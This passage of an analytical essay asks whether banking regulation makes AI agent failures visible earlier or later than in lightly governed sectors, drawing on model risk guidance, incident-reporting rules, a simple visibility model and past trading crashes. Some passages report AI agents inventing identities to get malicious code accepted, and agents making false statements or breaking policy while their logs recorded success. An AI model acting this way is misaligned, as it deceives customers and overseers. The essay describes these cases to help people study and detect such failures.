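# Heavily regulated sectors as leading or lagging indicators of autonomous AI failure

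## The question, and how finance is regulated

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human approval of each step. An agent that handles disputed card payments, for example, might read the customer's and merchant's records, decide who is right and send a refund before any employee looks at the case. Companies in many industries now use agents, and forecasters want to know where the agents' failures will appear first. An autonomous AI failure is an unintended harmful or unauthorized action by an AI agent, such as sending a refund to the wrong person or closing an account that nobody asked it to close. Deliberate misuse by an attacker should be counted separately because it depends on what attackers do as well as on how reliable agents are.

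Regulation could make finance reveal the failures of AI agents either earlier or later than other industries. One prediction is that failures will show up in finance first, because banks test their models, keep time-stamped records of what their systems did, and must notify a supervisor (a public authority that examines financial firms, often under confidentiality rules) when something serious breaks. A bank would therefore have a record of a malfunction that a start-up would fix without documenting. The other prediction is that failures will show up in finance later, because compliance departments slow the adoption of agents and restrict what they may do. Finance then has less exposure, meaning fewer consequential actions by AI agents in a given period, and so fewer failures. The failures that do occur tend to stay between the bank and its supervisor.

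If the first view is right, finance is a leading indicator, meaning that its failures become visible before similar failures appear elsewhere. If the second is right, finance is a lagging indicator, and its failures become visible only after similar ones elsewhere. Both definitions cover only failures that can occur both in finance and in other sectors. An agent at either a bank or a software company can delete records it was only meant to read, but a mispriced loan has no close counterpart at a software company.

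Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how early a failure becomes visible with how clearly it does. Three delays separate a fault from public understanding of it. The detection lag runs from the start of the fault to the firm's discovery of it, the disclosure lag from that discovery to public knowledge, and the explanation lag from public knowledge to a reliable account of the cause. If a software company's agent wipes a customer's database, the customer may complain online the same evening, so detection and disclosure together take a few hours, but outsiders may never see the logs. If a bank's agent does the same thing, the supervisor may know within days and the public only after two years, but the public may then get a full reconstruction. A bank may also log and study near misses, which are failures that a control stopped before they did harm, such as a wrong payment that was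 blocked, but outsiders are unlikely to hear of them.

### How a bank checks a model

The belief that finance records more rests largely on model risk management, a bank's practice of listing, testing, independently challenging and monitoring the models it relies on. In the United States, the standard text for fifteen years was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 crisis, before which banks had trusted risk models that underestimated how losses move together under stress. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, attributes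 it to banks' growing use of models, partly because new capital rules called for them.

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default is a typical example.

The bank enters the formula in an inventory of models that are in use, under development or recently retired. The formula's developers state what it is for, check the quality of the data and test whether it performs as intended. They also have to document it well enough that someone who has never seen it can understand how it works and what its limits are.

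The bank then validates the model, which means verifying that it performs as expected for its intended use. The validators generally neither built the model nor use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. They check whether its design is conceptually sound, meaning that the choice of variables and methods is well informed and agrees with published research and industry practice. A model bought from a vendor goes through the same checks as one built in the bank. Validation rests on a principle the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This requires incentives, competence and influence, so a validator who finds a flaw but whom the lending department can safely ignore does not provide effective challenge.

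The bank keeps checking the formula once it is in use, and the Federal Reserve wanted every model reviewed at least annually. In ongoing monitoring, the bank asks whether its products, clients or market conditions have changed enough to require an adjustment, and whether anyone has used the formula beyond its original purpose. It may also compare the estimates with an alternative model's. In outcomes analysis, it compares the estimates with what actually happened. Suppose the formula gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of defaulting within a year, so that about 20 should default. If 60 do, and the bank had set its limit at 30, it recalibrates or redevelops the formula. Even a diligent bank can't count the year's defaults until the year is over, so outcomes analysis can be slow to find some errors.

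An agent fits the procedure badly because outcomes analysis compares an estimate with a result, and a refund or a deleted file is an action. SR 11-7 does cover methods with qualitative inputs, but only where the output is quantitative; for other approaches, a footnote calls only for "a rigorous control process". It is therefore doubtful how much of an agent's work the 2011 definition covered. According to the American Banker piece, each model under SR 11-7 had its own owner, validator and performance thresholds, whereas several agents inside one business process pass their outputs to one another, so an early mistake can spread far before it reaches anyone responsible for catching it.

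### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC's bulletin of the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the model risk booklet in the agency's examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

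The new text is shorter on instructions and narrower in reach. The comparison below draws mostly on Sullivan & Cromwell.

| Point | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based software drop out |
| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC added one of $1 billion in 2017 | Most relevant above $30 billion in total assets |
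| Frequency of review | At least annually | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed suggestions, including on pay | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Duties of the board | Approve model policies and review them annually | No specific duties; clear roles and accountability in general |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation, contingency plans | Understanding the model, monitoring it and analyzing outcomes |
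| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks above the $30 billion threshold, but they add that a smaller bank may still need it if its models are numerous and complex or if it does business outside traditional community banking.

Neither document has the force of a statute or regulation. SR 11-7 was formally nonbinding but referred to "supervisory expectations", and Sullivan & Cromwell note that this left it unclear how examiners would treat a bank that departed from the guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a legal opinion for a senator, that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The American Banker piece takes the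 opinion to mean that the guidance carried full supervisory expectation whatever its label, but that seems to read too much into a decision about which documents Congress must receive.

The 2026 text is more explicit. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds, however, that the Federal Reserve and its partners may still act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk.

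### A gap or a handover

In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as machine-learning credit scores. The agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

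Some readers see a gap in coverage. The American Banker piece accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models poorly and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it, leaving each bank to work out alone how to test and independently challenge an agent. State attorneys general are also uneasy. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that federal agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The timing gives the complaint some weight, because the OCC had indicated that banks might extend generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions", according to *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a May note from the law firm Goodwin.

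Others, including Sullivan & Cromwell, argue that agents are still subject to supervision because the general expectations for risk management and governance apply to them. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the exclusion as a sign that the technology moves too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, and says banks must face its risks regardless. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, writes that examiners already have some tools they can use.

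The handover reading is the stronger account of the law, since the footnote itself refers banks to their general practices. It is less certain how strict general supervision will be. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the findings through which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. The OCC (2026) presented its measures that month as a way to focus supervisors on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticizing banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. The agencies have moved AI agents into general supervision in the same year that they narrowed the grounds on which examiners can object.

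A public consultation might have settled some of this. In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future" that would consider generative and agentic AI in particular. Nearly eight months later, it does not seem to have appeared. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, lists the April guidance but no such request.

On November 4 the OCC also released *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. Examiners may judge risk by the consequences of failure and by how much agency the bank has given the system, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent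 that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

This framework repeats much of the old procedure, but in more permissive language. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document what an agent is permitted to do, "may" keep a complete inventory and "may" include incidents in its internal reports. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks.

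Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, received a guide in September with questions, document requests and risk tiers. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

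This weakens the first prediction but does not overturn it. Confidence in that prediction comes from a regulatory regime built for statistical models, which does not directly apply to agents. A large bank may well test and log its agents as carefully as its credit models, but US supervisors do not require it to do so in a standard way, so two banks can keep quite different records of the same kind of failure.

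### Audit trails, incident reports and the software company

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of orders, decisions or actions from which an event can be reconstructed. Securities trading has the most developed example. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 613, which required US exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail that follows each order in stocks and listed options from its origin through any change, routing or cancellation to its execution. Such a trail shortens the explanation lag because investigators can establish which firm sent which order and when. It helps less in explaining why an agent placed an order. If an agent sold 10,000 shares, investigators would also need the instructions it received, the data it read and the tools it called, and those records exist only if the firm chose to keep them.

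Incident reporting rules affect a different delay, the one between recognizing an incident and reporting it. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) notes that US banks must tell their regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours. The European Union has its own deadlines. The 36 hours begin when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred, so the rule does not shorten the time taken to detect one. Accidental system failures count as well as attacks, but only if harm to a computer system or its data has materially disrupted the bank's business or is reasonably likely to. An agent that takes down a payment system would meet that test, but one that quietly approves the wrong loans for a month probably would not. The notice to the supervisor is confidential, so a bank can comply fully without the public learning of the incident.

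A software company that sets agents to work on its own code faces far less regulation than a financial firm. Most software development is a lightly governed sector, meaning an industry with no duty to validate its AI systems or report their failures to a supervisor. No general federal law in the United States makes such a company list its models, have outsiders challenge them or notify an authority when an agent deletes a live database. Some narrower duties exist, but a coding agent can do a lot of damage without triggering any of them. State laws require notice to people whose personal data has leaked, and a publicly traded company must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes developers of the most powerful AI models report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not cover ordinary firms that only use those models.

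The contrast between the two sectors is weaker where they do business with each other. A software company that sells an agent to a bank may have to agree by contract to testing, monitoring and notice of incidents, because the bank answers to its supervisor for what its vendors supply. How much the bank should ask for is under revision. The OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September 2026 and extended the comment period in November.

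## What decides when a failure becomes visible

The public learns of an agent's failure only at the end of a chain of events. The agent acts, the action goes wrong, no control stops it, someone notices, and someone tells. Validation, incident reporting and confidentiality affect different links in this chain, and some of them pull in opposite directions. A simple model helps to compare them. The number of failures that become visible in a sector each month is

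v = A × f × (1 − c) × d × p

Here A is exposure, the number of consequential actions agents take in a month, and f is the share of those actions that fail. Controls stop a share c of the failures, for example by blocking any refund above a set limit, and the rest do harm. Someone detects a harmful failure with probability d, and news of it then reaches a given audience with probability p. If failures arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for the first visible one is 1/v months, plus the detection and disclosure lags.

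*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split. It argues that a raw count of AI incidents combines how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often a given use does harm. A rise in reported failures may therefore mean only that agents are doing more work. The paper also lists the filters between an incident and a public database. One is attribution, which requires somebody to recognize that an AI system was at fault. Attribution belongs to d in the model above, and it could be a weak point for banks, whose staff might log an agent's wrong transfer as an ordinary processing error.

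Exposure in this sense is narrower than all the business that AI influences. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes between the exposure that a system's output influenced, the decisions that a failure affected, and the decisions where harm followed. A bank whose AI agents draft letters for employees to check and send has plenty of AI-influenced business, but its A is close to zero.

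### An invented example

The example below uses invented numbers and leaves the lags aside.

| Per month | Lightly governed sector | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (A) | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure rate (f) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures | 10 | 0.5 |
| Share stopped by controls (c) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Harmful failures | 8 | 0.05 |
| Chance of detection (d) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Chance of public disclosure (p) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
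| Failures visible to the public (v) | 0.4 | 0.0024 |
| Average wait for the first | 2.5 months | 421 months |

The public waits two and a half months for a failure in the lightly governed sector and about 35 years for one in finance, so the rates at which failures become public differ by a factor of 168. Exposure widens the gap by a factor of 20, controls by a factor of 8 and disclosure by a factor of 2, while better detection in finance narrows it by a factor of 1.9. If both sectors began using agents on the same day, the chance that finance would produce the first public case would be about 0.6 percent.

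Real values are hard to find. Surveys of how much autonomy financial firms give AI can narrow down A, and comparisons of mandatory reports with what firms knew can narrow down p. The failure rate is harder to estimate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) draws on 487 public disclosures, but cautions that they are a selected collection with no count of the agents in use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Insurers have the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calculates expected loss as severity times probability times usage, and suggests that insurers should ideally measure usage directly from a firm's systems, for example by counting calls to the AI model.

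### The firm, the supervisor and the public

The 421-month wait applies only to the public. If a bank tells its supervisor about 80 percent of the harmful failures it detects, p is 0.8, v rises to 0.038 a month, and the supervisor waits about 26 months. The banks' own logs fill faster because an entry requires no disclosure and near misses count. If banks notice 95 percent of all failures, including the ones their controls stop, they log a combined 0.475 a month, and the first entry at any bank appears after about 2 months. A single bank with a tenth of the sector's exposure would wait about 21 months for its own first entry.

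On these numbers, failures appear slightly earlier in the banks' logs than in public news from the lightly governed sector, but this compares logs with news. If software companies also logged their near misses, and noticed half of all failures, they would record five a month, the first within a week. Finance leads here only for someone who can see the banks' logs but not the software companies'. A bank supervisor is roughly in that position, provided it asks for the logs.

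The order would reverse for the public if finance had the same exposure as the lightly governed sector, while keeping its strict controls, and every harmful failure became public at once (d = p = 1). Finance would then produce one visible failure a month, against 0.4 in the other sector, and the wait would fall to 1 month. Neither change is enough alone: the wait is 21 months with equal exposure only and 20 months with immediate publicity only. Whether finance leads or lags therefore depends on who is observing.

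Citigroup, its regulators and the public learned of an April 2024 error at the bank at very different times, though people, not an AI agent, made the error. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), an employee entered a payment on a rarely used backup screen that pre-filled the amount field with 15 zeros. The employee did not delete the zeros, and a second official who checked the transaction missed the mistake. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment posted. The bank reversed the entry several hours later and told the Federal Reserve and the OCC. No money left the bank. The public learned of the error about ten months after it happened, when the Financial Times saw an internal account.

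### Near misses as early evidence

In an internal report, Citigroup counted 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so no comprehensive public count exists for the sector. *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss in same month* (Gillespie, 2025) describes another from April 2024, in which an employee pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount. The bank caught the error on the next business day and reported it to regulators.

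Records like these could be the earliest evidence about agents. When controls stop 90 percent of failures, a bank has nine near misses for every failure that does harm. Over a year, the banks in the invented example would log about six failures in 600,000 actions, but they would probably have harmed nobody yet, so their public record would still be empty. Dividing failures by actions gives a first estimate of f, though with only six events the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

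However, near misses are a biased sample. Controls catch the errors they were designed to catch, especially conspicuous ones. A mistaken credit of $81 trillion disrupts the bank's balances, but if an agent sends $280 to the wrong customer, the error may go unnoticed by everyone except the customer. A log of obvious errors that were blocked is therefore weak evidence about the plausible ones that get through.

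Near misses outside finance sometimes become public quickly. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) discusses a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 in which agents invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The test did no harm only because the maintainer refused, and the institute published the result. The paper also cautions that its record depends on what people disclose, so a sector with many published near misses may simply have more people willing to publish them.

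### The best case for each prediction

The case for finance as a leading indicator depends on d, and on p for the supervisor. Supervision seems to speed up discovery. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) examines more than 700,000 losses from failed processes, people, systems or outside events at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. Banks were more likely to discover a loss at any given point after it occurred where an index of supervision was higher. The comparison is between regions and years, so it doesn't show how banks compare with software companies, but the result is consistent with the case for finance.

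On this view, finance's low exposure is only a temporary obstacle. If it grew to about 530,000 actions a month, roughly half the exposure of the lightly governed sector, and the other numbers in the example stayed the same, the supervisor would see failures in finance as often as the public sees them in that sector. At equal exposure, the supervisor would wait only 1.3 months to see a failure. A supervisor that published what it learned would then give everyone an early warning.

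The case for finance as a lagging indicator is that good records can increase visible failures only so much, while caution can keep reducing them toward zero. Detection can't exceed 100 percent, so a sector that goes from noticing half of its failures to noticing all of them only doubles v. But if controls stop 99 percent of failures instead of 90, v falls to a tenth, and a bank that keeps agents away from consequential actions can reduce A to almost nothing. Finance would need about 8.4 million actions a month, more than eight times as many as the lightly governed sector, for the public to see failures equally often in both.

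Confidentiality also limits which failures become visible. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports of AI misbehavior from the social network X, notes that developers inside companies may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts. That applies to many software companies too, but hobbyists and small start-ups presumably have less to keep confidential than a bank does.

Both sides can find support in the work of Mengesha and colleagues. They place acute harms in regulated sectors among those most likely to enter a public database. Their example is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They place slow, diffuse harms among the least likely, and their example is a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern. Much of what could go wrong at a bank is more like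 the credit-scoring example than the car crash.

As long as finance has little exposure to autonomous AI, the case that regulated sectors are a lagging indicator for the public is stronger. For them to be a leading indicator, exposure would have to be much greater, or the audience would need access to the supervisor's files.

### How long the lags are

The example left out the lags, which can be long at banks. Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks took 251 days on average to discover a loss and another 184 to recognize it in their books. Banks discovered technology and infrastructure failures after 77 days, errors in transactions and processing after 254, and improper business practices after 566. Adding the average discovery lag of 251 days to the example would raise the supervisor's wait from 26 months to nearly 35.

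These figures predate AI agents and cover only losses of at least €20,000. They also leave out undiscovered losses, so the true average lag is probably longer. Near misses, which are more numerous than harmful failures, should also be found much sooner, because a control that blocks a payment reveals the error immediately.

AI failures seem to vary as much as the banks' losses did. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents set off no monitoring alert, and that people discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or users' complaints. Detection took minutes to hours for infrastructure failures but months for the slowest class. Because all 36 incidents eventually came to light, they are a poor guide to d, but they suggest that automatic alerts are not enough and that a sector with regular audits has an advantage.

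### Where the model is too simple

The formula 1/v applies when failures arrive one at a time. If many banks buy the same agent from one vendor, a faulty update may cause failures at all of them on the same day. *R-BED* states that expected losses add up whether or not they are linked, but everything beyond the average depends on the links. Suppose that failures in finance come in batches of 100. The supervisor still learns of 0.038 failures a month on average, but a batch arrives only once in 200 months. The average wait for the first report is then about 200 months instead of 26, and seven or eight reports arrive together. A long period without reports would therefore be poor evidence that the agents were safe.

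A vendor that serves both banks and software companies complicates the idea of a leading sector. The same fault may reach both at once, and the public will hear about it from the sector whose companies disclose more. Or a software company may fail first, and the vendor may repair the fault before it causes a failure at a bank. Finance would then neither lead nor lag, because it would have no case of that failure. Agents can also cause trouble in a sector that doesn't operate them. Marcus (2026), in *Breaking news*, quotes an October report by Axios that findings about AI agents had alarmed bank executives, who were hurrying to restrict access to their systems. Before counting cases, a forecaster has to define whether one like this belongs to finance or to the sector that ran the agent.

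The example also gave both sectors the same failure rate, f, mainly to isolate the effect of regulation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that two systems built on the same AI model can fail in very different ways depending on their instructions, safeguards, data and setting. Banks may give agents only simple, repetitive tasks, which would lower f, or ask them to follow long, complicated rules, which would raise it. Halving f in finance would double every wait for finance in the example.

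The terms also depend on one another. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes how people stop noticing errors when they supervise automated systems that are right most of the time. As agents improve and f falls, reviewers may become less attentive, which would lower c and d too. If the share of failures stopped in finance dropped from 0.9 to 0.8, harmful failures would double. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives a related formula that multiplies the chance of failure by the chance that a failure leads to harm and by the severity of that harm. Srivastava and Sah assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on how automated the system is, but acknowledge that this may not hold, for example because firms test their most automated systems more rigorously.

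The most awkward problem is an agent that reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to close disputed payments might close one without checking the customer's identity, and a log that records only whether the dispute was closed will show a success. Galletti (2026) warns banks in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that such actions can be hard to spot in real time and that the problems can compound as the agent keeps working.

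In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often AI agents broke requirements in customer service tasks recorded as successes. Three AI models handled simulated requests for an airline and a retailer, under written policies on matters such as refunds and authorization. The standard test checks mainly whether the agent reached the right end state. The researchers also checked whether it had followed the policies, reported data and rules truthfully, done what it claimed to have done, and respected the customer's wishes and questions. Between 27 percent (GPT-5) and 78 percent (Mistral-Large-3) of the recorded successes broke at least one of these requirements. An AI model did the grading, but the researchers read all 131 airline cases it had flagged and confirmed about 94 percent or more for each model.

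Newer models may do better, and many of the violations were false statements to customers rather than unauthorized actions. Even so, the result undermines the high d assumed for finance in the leading case. If half of an agent's harmful failures look like successes in the bank's log, d falls from 0.95 to about 0.48, slightly below the value for the lightly governed sector. A bank keeps its advantage only if it checks how its agents reached their results as well as the results themselves.

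### A credit-risk model adapted to agents

Banks already multiply probabilities in a similar way when they lend. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money lost in a default, times the amount owed at that point (the exposure at default). If a borrower has a 2 percent chance of defaulting on $100,000 and the bank would lose 60 percent of it, the expected loss is $1,200. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this formula to agents. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in their own names.

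| Credit risk | Nagaraj and Lee's version for an agent | Nearest term in the visibility model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of at least one harmful action in a session | A × f |
| Loss given default | Severity, after deducting what detection and repair can recover | Partly c and d |
| Exposure at default | "Blast radius": the records, accounts or money an action can reach | None |
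| No equivalent | No equivalent | p |

The probability of a harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step carries a risk h, the probability over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At a risk of 0.4 percent per step, one of the monograph's illustrative values, a 12-step session has a 4.7 percent chance of at least one harmful action. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles this chance, but their formula gives slightly less than double, 9.2 percent for 24 steps.

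Severity is the size of the harm times the share that the bank can't recover. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. Nagaraj and Lee include in the blast radius everything the agent could reach under stress, including permissions it has but doesn't normally use.

Multiplying averages can underestimate the expected loss when the three terms worsen together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions, 3 percent of them under attack. An attack raised the risk per step from 0.4 to 18 percent, cut the recoverable share from 85 to 25 percent and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. The product of the average values gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, while the simulation gave $1,775. Their trigger is deliberate misuse, but they treat an accidental cause such as a bad update as a similar common shock.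 In the visibility model, such a shock would increase the number of harmful failures while reducing the share detected.

Nagaraj and Lee stress that all these parameters are illustrative. Estimating them from real deployments remains an open problem. Their model estimates how much harm an agent will do, but it has no term for disclosure, so it can't predict who will learn of the harm or when. Detection reduces harm in their model, because the bank can reverse a wrong payment, but it increases the number of known failures in the visibility model. A bank that gets better at detection may therefore report more failures while its customers suffer less.

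Their distinction between reversible and irreversible harm does affect p. Citigroup could reverse its $81 trillion entry within hours, and without the leak the public might never have heard of it. A payment that the bank can't recall is harder to keep quiet, because someone outside the bank has gained or lost money. The first public failures of agents in finance may therefore be irreversible ones. But Nagaraj and Lee prove that, within their model, only prevention can bring irreversible harm within acceptable limits, not detection and repair. One way to prevent the harm is to make the action impossible for the agent. Banks that do this will block the actions whose failure the public would be most likely to notice.

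## Trading algorithm failures, 2007 to 2022

A trade on an exchange is even harder to keep quiet than a payment that a bank can't recall, because another firm is on the other side and the price becomes public almost immediately. Trading software has also long acted without a person approving each step. Trading failures are therefore a useful historical test of whether faults in automation come to light early in a regulated sector, although none of the programs involved was an AI agent.

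### August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical rules to choose stocks suffered unprecedented losses. Hedge funds were lightly regulated at the time. Most of their US managers did not have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and no authority held a full record of the funds' trades.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore studied these funds from outside by simulating one strategy of the kind they used. Each day the strategy buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. A short seller borrows a stock, sells it and has to buy it back later. If the average stock rose 1 percent yesterday, the strategy buys a stock that fell 2 percent and shorts an equal amount of one that rose 4 percent. It profits if the gap between them narrows. A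 general rise or fall in the market should matter little, because gains on one side offset losses on the other.

From the simulation and a database of hedge fund returns, Khandani and Lo inferred that someone had rapidly closed a large portfolio of this type. Closing it means selling the stocks it holds and buying back those sold short, which moves prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds lost money and came under pressure to sell too. Khandani and Lo thought the first seller was probably a fund with several strategies or a bank's own trading desk, perhaps after a lender demanded more collateral.

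Khandani and Lo described their evidence as indirect. In a later version, published in 2011, they dated the selling much more precisely, to 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2007, and a longer period on August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. But these estimates also relied on simulated portfolios, and no firm appears to have confirmed that it was the seller.

The losses were public. Khandani and Lo quote the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, who spoke the following week of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A literal 25-standard-deviation move should never happen even once, so the remark mostly shows how wrong the risk models were.

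### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock and futures prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC (2010) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, announced a review the same day. Their main report followed on September 30. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

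At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge stocks it already owned. E-mini contracts are futures on the S&P 500 stock index. The company set its algorithm to target sales equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

An algorithm that ties its sales to volume can sell too much when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, because this raises volume without adding long-term buyers. The rule seems cautious because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. If the market trades 100,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm's target for the next is 9,000. If fast traders then double the volume by reselling to one another, the target rises to 18,000.

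By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price then stabilized and began to recover. But many individual securities kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those at 2:40.

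Few people could see who had been selling during the crash. Twelve days later, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described a trader who had entered only sell orders from about 2:32 and had accounted for 9 percent of the volume. The agencies did not name the trader, because futures law generally forbids it. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the press had widely identified the trader as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

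The full reconstruction took nearly five months. The CFTC and SEC explained that trading now took microseconds, but that collecting data from different firms and exchanges was "neither standardized nor fully automated".

The E-mini alone had much better records, because it trades on a single exchange, which gives the CFTC a record of every transaction that includes the buyer's and seller's accounts. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, used these records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by behavior. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded often but kept its holdings small, and called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders. Those 16 had accounted for about a third of the trading volume over the previous three days.

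The high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as before it. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, so together they could not absorb an order for 75,000. Shortly before the five-second pause, the high-frequency traders also aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further. The study supports the official account but isn't independent of it, because the agencies drew on an early version of the study.

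Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades, so they could not see orders that were later canceled. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the complaint, Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at once and kept moving them so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to execute. On May 6 it ran for more than two hours before the crash and put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the price. Sarao pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and, in a proposed settlement announced in 2016, admitted the CFTC's allegations.

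How much this changed the explanation is debatable. The CFTC alleged only that Sarao contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, and the mutual fund company's order was about 20 times as large as his. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) had already concluded that there was "no one culprit". But the 2015 charges added deliberate misuse to what had looked like an accident. They also suggest that investigators can have records without knowing what to look for. The law firm Hagens Berman says that a whistleblower it represented prompted the cases, though it has an interest in saying so.

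### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to a function called Power Peg. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

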